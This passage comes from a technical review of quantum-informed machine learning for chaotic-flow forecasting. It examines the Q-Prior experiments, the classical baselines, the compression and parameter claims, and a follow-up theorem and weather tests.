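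Without a Q-Prior, a map of the velocity error showed errors above 10% in places. With the emulator's Q-Prior, errors were mostly below 4%, and with Garnet's they were smaller still and more evenly spread. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of "enhanced generalization and stability".

The map is weak evidence that the chip's Q-Prior was better. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values will usually give somewhat different forecasts, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated training of the forecasting network for the channel flow. They also don't say whether the map shows one moment or an average over time. If it shows one moment late in a rollout, a low error could be a bad sign. Suppose the speed at a point varies around its average with variance $\sigma^2$. A realistic forecast that has diverged from the true path has an expected squared error of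 $2\sigma^2$, because the forecast and the true speed vary independently. A forecast stuck at the average has an expected squared error of only $\sigma^2$.

The two Q-Priors also differ in more than the machine that produced them.

| | Emulator | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 15 | 10 |
| Possible strings | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Errors in gates and readout | None | Present, partly corrected |
| Predicted speed distribution | Almost matches the data | Peak too low and slightly displaced |
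| Velocity error | Mostly below 4% | Lower and more even |

Any difference between the forecasts could therefore come from the number of qubits, the resolution of the histogram, the noise, or chance. To isolate the chip's effect, the team would have to emulate the same ten-qubit circuit with the same bins, and then train the forecasting network several times with each Q-Prior.

The comparison shows that Garnet's noise did not make the Q-Prior useless, which was not certain beforehand. But it gives no reason to think the forecasts needed a quantum chip, since the emulator's Q-Prior also kept the flow moving.

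### The classical rivals

Wang and colleagues compared QIML with other neural networks on the channel flow, using the same kind of rollout for all of them.

| Model | Trainable parameters | Result in the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman network alone | 4,534,872 | Became nearly static |
| Koopman network with Garnet's Q-Prior | 4,534,872, plus about 240 angles | Kept its structure and kept changing |
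| Koopman network with a classical learned prior | 4,534,872, plus 124,418 | Good large-scale structure, but nearly static after about step 20 |
| Fourier neural operator | 35,971,333 | Drifted away from the true flow |
| Markov neural operator | 45,823,681 | Drifted away from the true flow |

A Fourier neural operator splits a frame into waves of different lengths, as an audio equalizer splits sound into frequencies. It multiplies the longer waves by learned weights and converts the result back into a frame. The team's version does this four times. Its Markov neural operator is similar but adds a safeguard for chaotic systems. If a frame is far outside the range of the training data, the model shrinks the frame to 80% of its size instead of using its own prediction.

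The Fourier and Markov neural operators are the largest models in the comparison, and both failed. Wang and colleagues say that QIML beat its rivals with "orders of magnitude fewer trainable parameters", but most of QIML's parameters are in its classical network. The whole model is about eight times smaller than the Fourier operator and ten times smaller than the Markov operator.

The result shows that a bigger network doesn't guarantee stability. It is weaker evidence about the Q-Prior, because the team didn't train either operator with the same statistical penalties. A Fourier neural operator with a Q-Prior might have remained stable too. Wang and colleagues also write that such operators usually learn under easier conditions than strict one-step forecasting, and that they have done well on systems with known equations, such as Kolmogorov flow.

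The classical learned prior is a closer test, since it changes only the source of the statistics. The team used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic samples, in this case single speeds. With 124,418 parameters, it reproduced the speed distribution nearly as well as the Q-Prior. A smaller version with 300 parameters, about as many as the Q-Prior, didn't train stably and produced an overly smooth distribution.

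With the large autoencoder as its prior, the forecast looked realistic at first. After about step 20 it changed less and less until it was nearly static. It also had slightly too little energy in the smallest eddies. Wang and colleagues suggest that small errors in the autoencoder's distribution accumulated during the rollout.

This explanation is possible, but a histogram of speeds does little to prevent freezing. In their paper on *DySLIM*, a classical method for preserving a chaotic system's statistics, Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can preserve any distribution by returning its input unchanged. If consecutive frames are similar, such a model would also have a low one-step prediction error.

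The freezing in the autoencoder's case is therefore unsurprising, but it is unclear why the Q-Prior prevented it. Both priors described the same distribution of speeds and, according to Wang and colleagues, differed only slightly. Those small differences may have been enough to prevent freezing. Alternatively, training may sometimes produce a network that freezes and sometimes one that doesn't, with the prior only changing how likely each result is. Several training runs with each prior would show which explanation is right.

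### The missing control

Wang and colleagues conclude that the Q-Prior is the "key enabling component" of their method. Coveney goes further in an interview with the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, saying that the quantum circuit extracts statistical information that purely classical models tend to miss, and that its compact description of the data leads directly to better forecasts.

The experiments support part of this reading. On the channel flow, the network worked only with statistical guidance. But that guidance was a histogram that the team could have calculated directly from the training data, and the circuit was trained to reproduce it.

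Wang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to replace $p_\theta$ with the measured histogram and leave everything else the same. They compare the Q-Prior with no prior, which shows whether the statistics help, and with an autoencoder, which shows whether one particular classical model can learn them. Neither comparison shows whether a model needs to learn the statistics or whether the histogram would be enough.

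The measured histogram would also be more precise than Garnet's. The channel flow's training set contains 476 frames of 4,096 points, or about 1.9 million values. With 256 bins, the average bin would hold about 7,600 values, compared with 78 of Garnet's 20,000 shots. The advantage is smaller than this ratio because neighbouring points in a fluid are not independent. The measured histogram would also be free of gate and readout errors.

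If the measured histogram kept the forecast moving as well as the Q-Prior did, the improvement would come from the statistics, and the quantum circuit would add nothing to the accuracy. If the Q-Prior did better, the circuit would have to be improving the histogram, perhaps by smoothing it. The team could then test whether smoothing the measured histogram had the same effect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large classical generative models trained on the invariant measure "could achieve comparable predictive performance". They base their claim to an advantage on the compactness of the quantum description rather than on forecast accuracy.

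Their follow-up leaves this gap open because it tests no version of the channel-flow model that uses the measured statistics directly. It compares four versions: one without the Q-Prior, one with the single-site Q-Prior, one that adds a constraint on how the speeds at two points eight grid steps apart vary together, and one that adds constraints on larger groups of values. Wang and colleagues find that once the model includes the pair constraint, the more complicated constraints "appear largely redundant" and may compete with the others during training.

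### DySLIM, a method without a quantum circuit

DySLIM shows that statistics taken straight from the data can stabilize forecasts. Schiff and colleagues, at Cornell Tech and Google Research, published it a year before the first UCL preprint. They add two penalties to an ordinary prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(U_0,\hat U_\ell) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(U_\ell,\hat U_\ell).$$

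Here $U_0$ is a batch of true starting frames, $\hat U_\ell$ contains the model's forecasts $\ell$ steps later, and $U_\ell$ contains the true frames at that later time. Each penalty compares the distribution of the forecasts in $\hat U_\ell$ with that of the true frames in $U_\ell$. The distributions should match, even if individual forecasts differ from their own true frames.

The method needs no Q-Prior because the maximum mean discrepancy works directly on samples. It also compares whole frames instead of individual speeds, so it can penalize a frame whose parts are in the wrong places, which a single-site histogram cannot detect.

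Schiff and colleagues tested DySLIM on the Lorenz-63 model, three equations for a heated fluid, and on two systems the UCL team later used, including Kolmogorov flow on the same 64 × 64 grid. They trained every model with five random seeds and combined DySLIM with three ways of training. One-step training uses only the next frame. Curriculum training gradually lengthens the rollout. The pushforward method trains the model on frames it produced.

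| Kolmogorov flow, errors × 100 | Energy spectrum | Distribution of values | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 2.77 → 1.84 | 16.2 → 5.55 | 5.39 → 2.45 |
| Curriculum | 5.35 → 1.64 | 9.66 → 4.76 | 3.50 → 2.83 |
| Pushforward | 3.19 → 2.46 | 4.64 → 4.51 | 3.68 → 0.72 |

The figure before each arrow is the error without DySLIM. All nine errors fell, some by about two-thirds. But with one-step training, a version of the spectrum error that gives more weight to the most energetic structures rose from 0.44 to 0.85. Without DySLIM, the forecasts tended to smooth out towards the average flow, much like the UCL team's channel forecast. The penalties added little to the training time, which rose from 74 to 76 hours in one typical case.

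Wang and colleagues cite DySLIM and object that estimating an invariant measure from samples can take a lot of computation and be inaccurate in high-dimensional systems. Schiff and colleagues partly confirmed this in their work on DySLIM, where the penalty that compares forecasts with the starting frames became uninformative as the dimension grew, because a small batch covers so little of the attractor. They switched that penalty off for Kolmogorov flow. But the UCL circuit also learns from samples of the simulation. It avoids the problem of many dimensions by describing only one speed at a time, which an ordinary histogram can also do.

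The UCL team could have tested its method against DySLIM. Wang and colleagues mention that Schiff and colleagues had already used the same Kuramoto–Sivashinsky dataset, but they didn't include DySLIM among the methods they compared. The published percentages don't show which method is better, because the two groups used different networks and different measures of error.

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, Schiff and colleagues found one-step training too unstable to use, even with DySLIM. The UCL network also learned from single steps, but its forecasts remained stable for 500 steps without a Q-Prior. Its Koopman design, which uses a matrix that nearly preserves length, may partly explain this.

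### Conditional priors from Shanghai

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the channel-flow result. The nearest thing to an outside test of QIML is the later study by Zhou and colleagues at the Shanghai company TuringQ and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They used the UCL team's forecasting networks and data for two systems but designed their own quantum priors.

The UCL circuit learns one distribution for one set of conditions, such as a particular Reynolds number. To avoid training a new circuit whenever conditions change, Zhou and colleagues fed the condition into the circuit as an extra rotation angle. They trained a single circuit on data from five values of the condition, then used it for values in between. For the Lorenz-63 model, they varied the strength of the heating and tested the circuit at 96 values they had not trained it on.

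They measured its accuracy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. They also trained three other models of almost the same size on the same data.

| Conditional model | Trainable weights | Average divergence at the 96 new values |
|---|---|---|
| Their quantum circuit | 2,976 | 0.00053 |
| Circuit with the UCL team's pattern of gates | 2,976 | 0.00056 |
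| Small classical network | 2,963 | 0.00124 |
| Another quantum design | 2,976 | 0.00132 |

Zhou and colleagues' circuit had a divergence 56.9% lower than the classical network's. This may not reflect a quantum benefit, because the models did not start out equal. All three quantum models began from a distribution that already contained averages of the training data, so they only had to learn the corrections. The researchers don't describe a similar head start for the classical network. One of the quantum models also did slightly worse than the classical network, so using a quantum model did not by itself guarantee a better result.

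There is also no comparison here with simple interpolation. The circuit learned from five tables of 256 frequencies each, and interpolating between them could provide an estimated table for a new condition. Together, the five tables contain fewer numbers than the circuit has weights.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an eight-qubit circuit of the UCL type, with 192 angles, for a single heating value. It fitted the Lorenz data poorly, with a divergence of 0.071, about 120 times that of Zhou's own circuit. But the conditional circuit with the UCL gate pattern did almost as well as Zhou's once it had more layers and the better starting point. The poor fit was probably due to the small circuit's size or starting state rather than its type of gates.

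They then used their priors to train forecasting networks, adding one penalty for the difference between the predicted statistics and the prior.

| System | Forecast length | Mean squared error without prior | With prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov flow | 318 steps | 196.34 | 66.74 | 66.0% |
| Lorenz-63 | 500 steps | 74.50 | 50.02 | 32.9% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 500 steps | 3.413 | 3.364 | 1.42% |

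The Kolmogorov result is ten times the UCL team's 6.57%, but the two figures come from different experiments. Zhou and colleagues forecast vorticity, the local rotation of the fluid, instead of velocity. Their prior describes how the flow's vorticity is divided among structures of different sizes and directions. They also trained for 100 epochs instead of 500. Their network without a prior failed badly, producing exaggerated bands by step 100 that hardly changed afterwards.

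Most of the improvement came from removing those bands. Averaged over time and test runs, the mean squared error is the sum of two parts, the squared error of the average flow and the variance of the remaining error. Zhou and colleagues report that the error of the average flow fell from 96.68 to 0.62. If they averaged over the same 318 steps, this accounts for

$$\frac{96.68-0.62}{196.34-66.74}\approx 74\%$$

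of the total reduction. The prior mainly restored a realistic average flow, and only about a quarter of the gain came from anything else. That is still valuable, since the forecast also recovered its changing eddies and a nearly correct distribution of vorticity. It also fits the idea that a statistical penalty helps most when the network would otherwise collapse.

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the error fell by only 1.42%, compared with 17.25% in the UCL paper. Zhou and colleagues used the same type of network and the same data, so this is the closest check on the UCL team's headline figure. The smaller reduction doesn't contradict that figure, because the prior described the slope and curvature of the solution instead of its values. The error was also measured over 500 steps instead of 100, and late in a rollout even a good forecast no longer follows the true path. The statistics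 improved more, with the divergence for slope and curvature falling by 31.2% in the second half of the rollout. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network had little room to improve because it already reproduced these statistics well.

Each system had only one network trained with the prior and one without it, so the results don't show how much of any difference is due to chance. The Kolmogorov test also used a Reynolds number that was among the circuit's five training values, so the 66.0% figure doesn't measure how well the circuit handles new conditions.

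No quantum hardware contributed to these forecasts either. Zhou and colleagues calculated the priors on ordinary computers because their circuit was too long to run reliably on a quantum chip. When they translated it for an IBM chip, it needed 28,462 controlled-Z gates, compared with roughly 72 in the UCL circuit on Garnet. They put the chance of a run without a gate error at about $5\times10^{-46}$. They also built a separate prior from measurements on an optical quantum device, using a classical model trained to combine the device's responses. That prior was less accurate than the one from the simulated circuit, and they didn't use it to train a forecasting network.

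Like the UCL team, Zhou and colleagues compare their forecasts only with a network that has no quantum prior. They trained the circuit on the measured statistics for the Kolmogorov flow, but they don't report a forecast that uses those statistics directly.

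## Whether the compact quantum description is an advantage

The UCL team claims an advantage in memory, not speed. Wang and colleagues call it "a representational and memory advantage that translates directly into a performance advantage". For the channel flow, each circuit has at most about 300 adjustable angles, and a full set of stored circuits takes roughly 2 megabytes, against about 500 megabytes for the simulation data. These sizes are right, but nearly all of the saving comes from keeping only a histogram, which an ordinary file can hold in about the same space.

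Wang and colleagues hope the saving will change how computing centres share data. They imagine a central quantum processor that trains a Q-Prior once and sends remote computers its few kilobytes instead of hundreds of gigabytes of raw data. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that a comparable classical model would need "orders of magnitude more parameters" to capture the same correlations.

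### How much space a plain histogram needs

A snapshot of the channel flow takes up 885 kilobytes, since it stores three velocity components at each of 192 × 192 points and uses 8 bytes per value. All 595 snapshots take up 526 megabytes, which the team rounds to 500. One stored circuit takes up 4.3 kilobytes, of which 1.9 kilobytes are its 240 angles and the rest is file overhead.

At 8 bytes per bin, a histogram with 1,024 bins needs 8.2 kilobytes. With 256 bins, the number the team used on Garnet, it needs 2 kilobytes.

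| Stored for each snapshot | Size | All 595 snapshots | Compression from 500 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, 1,024 bins | 8.2 kB | 4.9 MB | 100:1 |
| Circuit file | 4.3 kB | 2.5 MB | 200:1 |
| Histogram, 256 bins | 2.0 kB | 1.2 MB | 410:1 |
| The 240 angles alone | 1.9 kB | 1.1 MB | 440:1 |

At the resolution of the Garnet run, the circuit file is twice as large as the histogram, and the angles alone are only 6% smaller than the histogram. With 1,024 bins, the angles take up about a quarter of the histogram's size, but this saving is much smaller than the factor of 100 saved by making the histogram.

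The circuit compares much better in size with 15 qubits, where a histogram has 32,768 bins and takes up 262 kilobytes, about 60 times as much as the circuit file. But each velocity component has only 36,864 values per snapshot, about one per bin, so a histogram this fine mostly records chance. The number of bins is also a poor measure of how much there is to store, because a centre and a width describe a bell curve completely, whether it has 1,024 bins or 32,768.

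A compression ratio means little without a measure of the information kept. Storing only the average speed of the whole flow would take 8 bytes, a ratio of about 60 million to one, but would be useless for guiding a forecast. The Q-Prior keeps more information than that, but of the same kind as the histogram the team trained it on.

The forecasting network compares its output with probabilities, so someone also has to run or emulate the circuit to convert the angles into probabilities. Because training on a chip adapts the angles to that chip's errors, a different chip or a noise-free emulator would produce a somewhat different histogram from the same angles. To share Garnet's Q-Prior reliably with another laboratory, the team would have to send the histogram.

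### Where the paper's ratios disagree

Wang and colleagues give two compression ratios for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data, about 1,200:1 and 250:1. Both start from 300 megabytes, but the reported size of the Q-Priors varies. It is 0.25 megabytes in the main table, 1.2 megabytes in the supplement (calculated from 1,200 circuits of 1 kilobyte each), and 1.4 megabytes elsewhere in the main text.

The larger ratio, 1,200:1, is probably a mistake. In the supplement, one simulated trajectory takes up 0.25 megabytes before any compression, and there are 1,200 trajectories. Someone may have copied the 0.25 megabytes into the column for the Q-Priors, in which case the ratio is just the number of trajectories.

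For Kolmogorov flow, the main table gives 1,000:1, while the supplement gives 360:1 for a single trajectory. The channel-flow ratios are more consistent, at 200:1 to 250:1, but they depend on a generous baseline. The 500 megabytes of channel-flow data include three velocity components at full resolution. Counting only one component, about 170 megabytes, lowers the ratio to 68:1. The forecasting network received only 64 × 64 points per frame, a total of 19.5 megabytes in double precision, which gives a ratio of about 8:1. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the team did measure the saving against reduced data.

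### Comparing the number of parameters

The team's other argument for compactness compares the circuit with neural networks. Wang and colleagues estimate that the lightest fully connected network able to represent an arbitrary distribution over 1,024 points would need about 250,000 weights, while their circuit for the same number of outcomes has at most 300 angles. But a plain table of the distribution contains only 1,023 independent numbers, so the network has about 250 times as many parameters as the table. Using 240 angles instead of the table reduces the number of parameters only by a factor of about four.

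The team's autoencoder is also far larger than the distribution it describes, and the failure of its smaller version shows only that this type of network performs badly with fewer parameters. A fairer small model for comparison would be a sum of ten bell curves, which has 29 adjustable numbers (ten centres, ten widths and nine independent weights). The team doesn't report trying one.

An emulator is an even closer alternative, since it can quickly convert the angles into all the probabilities. This lets a classical computer use the same 240-parameter description, as the team's emulated Q-Priors already do. Entanglement may help the circuit describe a distribution compactly, but at this size a classical computer can get the same benefit.

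Other groups' results don't suggest a large saving either. The UCL-type circuit that Zhou and colleagues tested fitted its target poorly, and even so, storing its angles took only a quarter fewer numbers than storing the table. They say their own circuit, which covers a range of conditions, needs 84.7% fewer weights than 101 separate UCL circuits, but that figure isn't a comparison with stored tables. In *Quantum Machine Learning for Climate Modelling*, Schwabe, Pastori and colleagues (2026) trained a quantum neural network to predict cloud cover and found that it performed about as well as a classical network of the same size.

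### Holevo's bound and what samples can reveal

The theoretical case for the Q-Prior begins with the number of amplitudes, which is about a quadrillion for fifty qubits. But nobody can read back a table that large from them. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring $n$ qubits can recover at most $n$ bits of a message, however it was encoded. For example, if a sender encodes one of 2,048 equally likely messages in ten qubits, the receiver will identify it correctly at most half the time.

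Holevo's bound applies separately to each preparation of the qubits, and the circuit prepares them afresh for every shot, so the 20,000 shots can yield up to 200,000 bits. The bound was therefore never an obstacle to reading a ten-qubit histogram, and QIML had no need to circumvent it, which Wang and colleagues write that it does by extracting only the invariant measure and not the full dataset. The number of shots does become an obstacle for larger circuits.

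With 20,000 shots and 1,024 fairly even bins, chance alone puts about 9% of the probability in the wrong bins. Each additional qubit doubles the number of shots needed to keep that accuracy. A 30-qubit histogram would need 21 billion shots, which would take about seven weeks at 5,000 per second.

Estimating an average takes far fewer shots than estimating the full histogram. For a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, 20,000 shots give the average with a typical error of at most 0.35 percentage points, however many qubits there are. Similarly, the sample an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country. The maximum mean discrepancy benefits because it compares averages, but the Kullback–Leibler term needs the full histogram.

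The team's formal argument combines two statements:

$$C(\mu,\epsilon) \ll 2^n, \qquad S = \mathrm{poly}(k, 1/\epsilon).$$

Here $C$ is the amount of information needed to specify the invariant measure $\mu$ to accuracy $\epsilon$. The researchers argue that $C$ is small because a chaotic system settles on an attractor that fills little of the space of possible states. $S$ is the number of samples needed to train a circuit with $k$ angles, and it grows only as a power of $k$ and of the required precision.

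Both statements may be true, but neither is a reason to prefer a quantum computer. If a measure contains little information, it may also have a short classical description. A classical program can also estimate averages from samples drawn directly from the simulation data.

### The missing lower bound

To prove a memory advantage, the team would need a lower bound on the number of parameters that any classical model of a given kind requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that "a fully rigorous lower bound for SRB measures remains an open problem". SRB (Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen) measures are the invariant measures that chaotic flows typically have.

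The researchers give reasons to expect that such measures are hard to model classically, but no proof. The attractor often has a fractal shape, so a model has to rule out a vast number of states that the system never visits. Predicting the next state from a coarse description may require a long history. Disturbances also spread through the whole system and link distant parts of it. Many classical models assume that each variable depends directly on only a few others, and may need a huge number of parameters when that assumption fails. Quantum circuits can link all their qubits with relatively few layers.

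This argument concerns the invariant measure of the whole system. A circuit would need 4,096 qubits to represent that measure for a 64 × 64 frame, even with only one bit per point. The circuit on Garnet had ten qubits, and its histogram of single speeds contains neither the fractal attractor nor the links between distant points.

The same problem affects the team's point about sampling. Wang and colleagues note that Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common classical method, explores a distribution in small random steps and can get stuck in one region for a long time, whereas a circuit produces independent samples directly. This could matter for the full measure, but to sample from a histogram, a classical computer only needs to draw a random number and look up the matching bin.

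### What the follow-up proves

IQM announced in June 2026 that a follow-up preprint has "a proven quantum-classical separation at its core". The preprint is Wang, Xue and colleagues' *Foundations of Practical Quantum Advantage in Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Chaos* (2026), later retitled *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures*. It does prove a separation, but its theorem compares two ways of measuring a quantum state and does not provide the missing lower bound on memory.

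The follow-up's circuit uses $q$ qubits for each of $k$ places in the fluid, so it has $n = kq$ qubits. A full table of how often each combination of values occurs contains $2^{kq}-1$ independent numbers, which is 32,767 for three places with five qubits each. Treating the places as independent would take only 93 numbers but lose every correlation between places. A circuit may capture the correlations with far fewer parameters than the table, if a reasonably small circuit can produce the distribution. Wang and colleagues concede that an efficient classical model may also exist, so they base the separation on reading information out of the circuit rather than on storing it.

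The theorem is about Pauli observables. To evaluate one, an experimenter measures X, Y or Z on each qubit, or leaves the qubit out. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the observable is the average of the product of these results. Z is the usual measurement that distinguishes 0 from 1, while X and Y are sensitive to the phases of the amplitudes. Ten qubits have $4^{10}$, or about a million, such observables.

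In the task that the theorem covers, the experimenter has to finish all the measurements before learning which observable to estimate. The estimate must be within $\eta$ of the true size of the average, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. An experimenter who measures two copies of the state together needs

$$M_Q = O\!\left(\eta^{-4}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

pairs of copies, regardless of the number of qubits. One who measures a single copy at a time needs at least a number proportional to $2^n$, even if earlier results guide each new measurement.

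Two copies help because a Bell measurement on a qubit and its copy reveals three products at once: X on one times X on the other, and the same for Y and Z. With a single copy, measuring X destroys the information that a Z measurement would have given. The experimenter performs a Bell measurement on every matching pair of qubits and keeps the results. When someone later names an observable, multiplying the relevant results within each pair of copies and then averaging over all the pairs gives the square of its expectation value. The sign is lost, so the theorem covers only the size.

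For $\eta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a standard statistical bound gives about 3,700 pairs for any number of qubits. The team's simulations typically needed 500 to 800. The researchers compare this number with classical shadows, a method that measures one copy at a time and needs about $3^n/\eta^2$ copies. At 16 qubits that is 1.1 billion, about 1.3 million times as many. The theorem guarantees only growth in proportion to $2^n$, so it does not establish this ratio, and classical shadows may not be the best single-copy method.

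The theorem counts the copies needed by an experimenter who has unlimited classical computing afterwards. It therefore doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard to compute, and no faster algorithm could overturn it. But it assumes that the experimenter knows nothing about the state beyond what can be learned from the copies. A QIML user also knows the circuit and all its angles. For 16 qubits, an emulator can calculate any of these observables from the angles, including its sign, without measuring any copies.

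The proof also uses states that are completely random except for a slight bias in one hidden observable, which the experimenter has to detect. A noise-free Q-Prior circuit never produces such states, and the theorem does not show that any particular trained circuit is hard to read one copy at a time.

### Whether the theorem covers the Garnet circuits

The theorem does not cover the April Q-Prior, because the team measured only 0s and 1s on Garnet, which reveals only the Z-type observables. These are all compatible, so the team can use one set of ordinary shots to answer any later question about them. At the same accuracy and confidence, about 150 single copies are enough for one question, far fewer than the two-copy method needs. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues state that the lower bound does not apply to this restricted case.

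For the follow-up, the team also ran the two-copy measurement on IQM's Garnet chip for circuits of up to ten qubits, where two copies fill the chip, and on the 54-qubit Emerald chip for circuits of 12 to 16 qubits. The number of pairs stayed roughly constant as the circuits grew, as the theorem predicts. These runs demonstrate the measurement method on trained circuits, but they don't show that the extra observables contain anything useful about the data.

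A histogram doesn't determine the phases. The states $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ both give 0 and 1 equally often, yet an X measurement always gives +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If the training data fix only the frequencies of 0 and 1, the expected value of X depends on phases in the circuit's output state that the data don't constrain.

The researchers address this for the channel flow by giving the phase a physical meaning. They store the local direction of the flow, an angle $\theta$, as the phase of a qubit:

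$$|\psi(\theta)\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|0\rangle + e^{i\theta}|1\rangle\right).$$

Measuring the qubits for two places then shows how closely the flow directions there agree. On IQM's chips, the typical error in this directional coherence was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classical computer can calculate the same quantity exactly by averaging over the data, and the team checked the chips against these exact values.

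Measuring the directional coherence does not require the exponential saving either. It involves only two places, and the number of measurements needed to estimate a two-qubit observable one copy at a time does not grow with the size of the rest of the circuit. Wang and colleagues suggest using more complicated combinations of phases to find a quantity that has a physical meaning and also lies "in the separation regime".

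They define a practical quantum advantage as a proven separation together with a useful application of the same mechanism, and say they meet both conditions "at complementary levels". The proof covers arbitrary observables of unknown states, but the applications use simple statistics of known data.

### The weather forecasts

The most practical test in the follow-up is a weather forecast. Wang and colleagues trained their forecasting network on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a global record of past weather, and tested it on data from 2016 and 2017. The network predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, with about half the atmosphere's mass below it. Its Q-Prior supplies a covariance, which measures how the values at two places vary together.

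The team scores the forecasts by anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions. A perfect forecast scores 1 and one with no skill scores about 0. The Q-Prior raised the score by 10% two days ahead and by 39% ten days ahead. But the ten-day score rose only from 0.082 to 0.114, so both forecasts had very little skill by then. Wang and colleagues describe the benefit at this range as stability rather than accuracy.

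A later version of the preprint also reports a control that the April paper lacks. The team replaced the quantum covariance with a comparable classical one and concluded that the improvement comes from constraining the statistics. The forecasts therefore give no reason to prefer a quantum source for the covariance. The team emulated the circuits for these forecasts instead of running them on a quantum chip.

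The researchers report a better result for compactness. With the same number of parameters, the Q-Prior's covariance had a relative error of 0.023%, compared with 0.37% for the best compressed classical model they tried. This is a fairer comparison than any in the April paper. But the covariance is a single number that a computer can calculate from the data and store in 8 bytes. The Q-Prior used in the hardware runs also matched the covariance but not the whole distribution. Its values at the two locations had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.91 in the data.

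A quantum description would be most valuable for complicated statistics involving many places, because tables of these statistics grow exponentially with the number of places. So far, such statistics have hardly improved the forecasts. Replacing the weather covariance with the complete joint distribution for the two places raised the anomaly correlation six days ahead from 0.3255 to 0.3294. For the channel flow, adding correlations of up to eighth order changed the agreement with the test data by 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quantum memory offers "a richer statistical object than present predictors need to consume".

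### Critics of quantum advantage and the team's reply

Claims of quantum advantage have often failed because someone found a better classical method. Wang and colleagues cite *The Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, a survey by Huang, Choi, McClean and Preskill, on this point, and accept that many apparent advantages only reflected immature classical methods. For example, Ewin Tang's classical algorithm for recommending products to customers removed an earlier quantum algorithm's exponential advantage. The Q-Prior is more vulnerable to such a challenge than that quantum algorithm was, because its classical alternative, a histogram, existed before the circuit.

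The proven advantages in learning mostly involve quantum data. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) lists several examples, including predicting properties of quantum states and learning how a quantum process behaves. A learner in these tasks may have only copies of an unknown state, which is the situation the follow-up's theorem describes. Velocities in a fluid, however, are classical numbers that anyone can copy and count.

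The UCL researchers reply that they "do not assert that QIML holds an unassailable advantage". They say they began with a practical problem, the failure of long forecasts, whereas many others look for a theoretical advantage first and a use later. They also doubt that classical models could match how the circuit compresses data "logarithmically", which means representing $2^n$ values with $n$ qubits.

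That doubt may be justified for large circuits that nobody can emulate, but not for ten or fifteen qubits. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about the theory in the follow-up. They write that proving the Q-Prior's value for forecasting classical systems would require either data from a quantum process or a proven link between the hard-to-measure observables and the stability of long forecasts, neither of which they have yet.

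### What larger problems would need

Wang and colleagues estimate that a weather or ocean model with 1,024 × 1,024 grid points would need 30 to 50 qubits. Twenty are enough to give each of the roughly one million points its own bit string, and the rest would represent additional quantities. The researchers expect such a circuit to need a two-qubit gate fidelity above 99.9% and 50 to 100 layers, well beyond the 20 layers they consider practical in the near future. The larger problem may therefore require better chips.

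For a simple chain of qubits, the share of shots without an error in any controlled-Z gate would be:

| Circuit | Controlled-Z gates | At Garnet's 99.29% | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 qubits, 8 layers | 72 | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 50 qubits, 20 layers | 980 | 0.09% | 38% | 91% |
| 30 qubits, 50 layers | 1,450 | 0.003% | 23% | 87% |
| 50 qubits, 100 layers | 4,900 | Practically none | 0.7% | 61% |

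A fidelity of 99.9% would make the smaller of these circuits usable with error mitigation. For circuits at the upper end of the team's estimate, fewer than one shot in a hundred would be free of gate errors at that fidelity, so it would have to be closer to 99.99%. Coveney similarly told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that a small, accurate set of qubits is more useful for QIML than a larger, noisier one.

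The weather application in the follow-up needs fewer qubits. Wang and colleagues plan to use five for each of two or three places, or 20 to 30 for the two copies together, again with a fidelity of about 99.9%. Each copy would have only 10 to 15 qubits, no more than the circuits the team already emulates. For a quantum chip to offer a description that classical computers can't reproduce, the Q-Prior would have to cover many more places at once, and the forecasts would have to benefit from the additional correlations.
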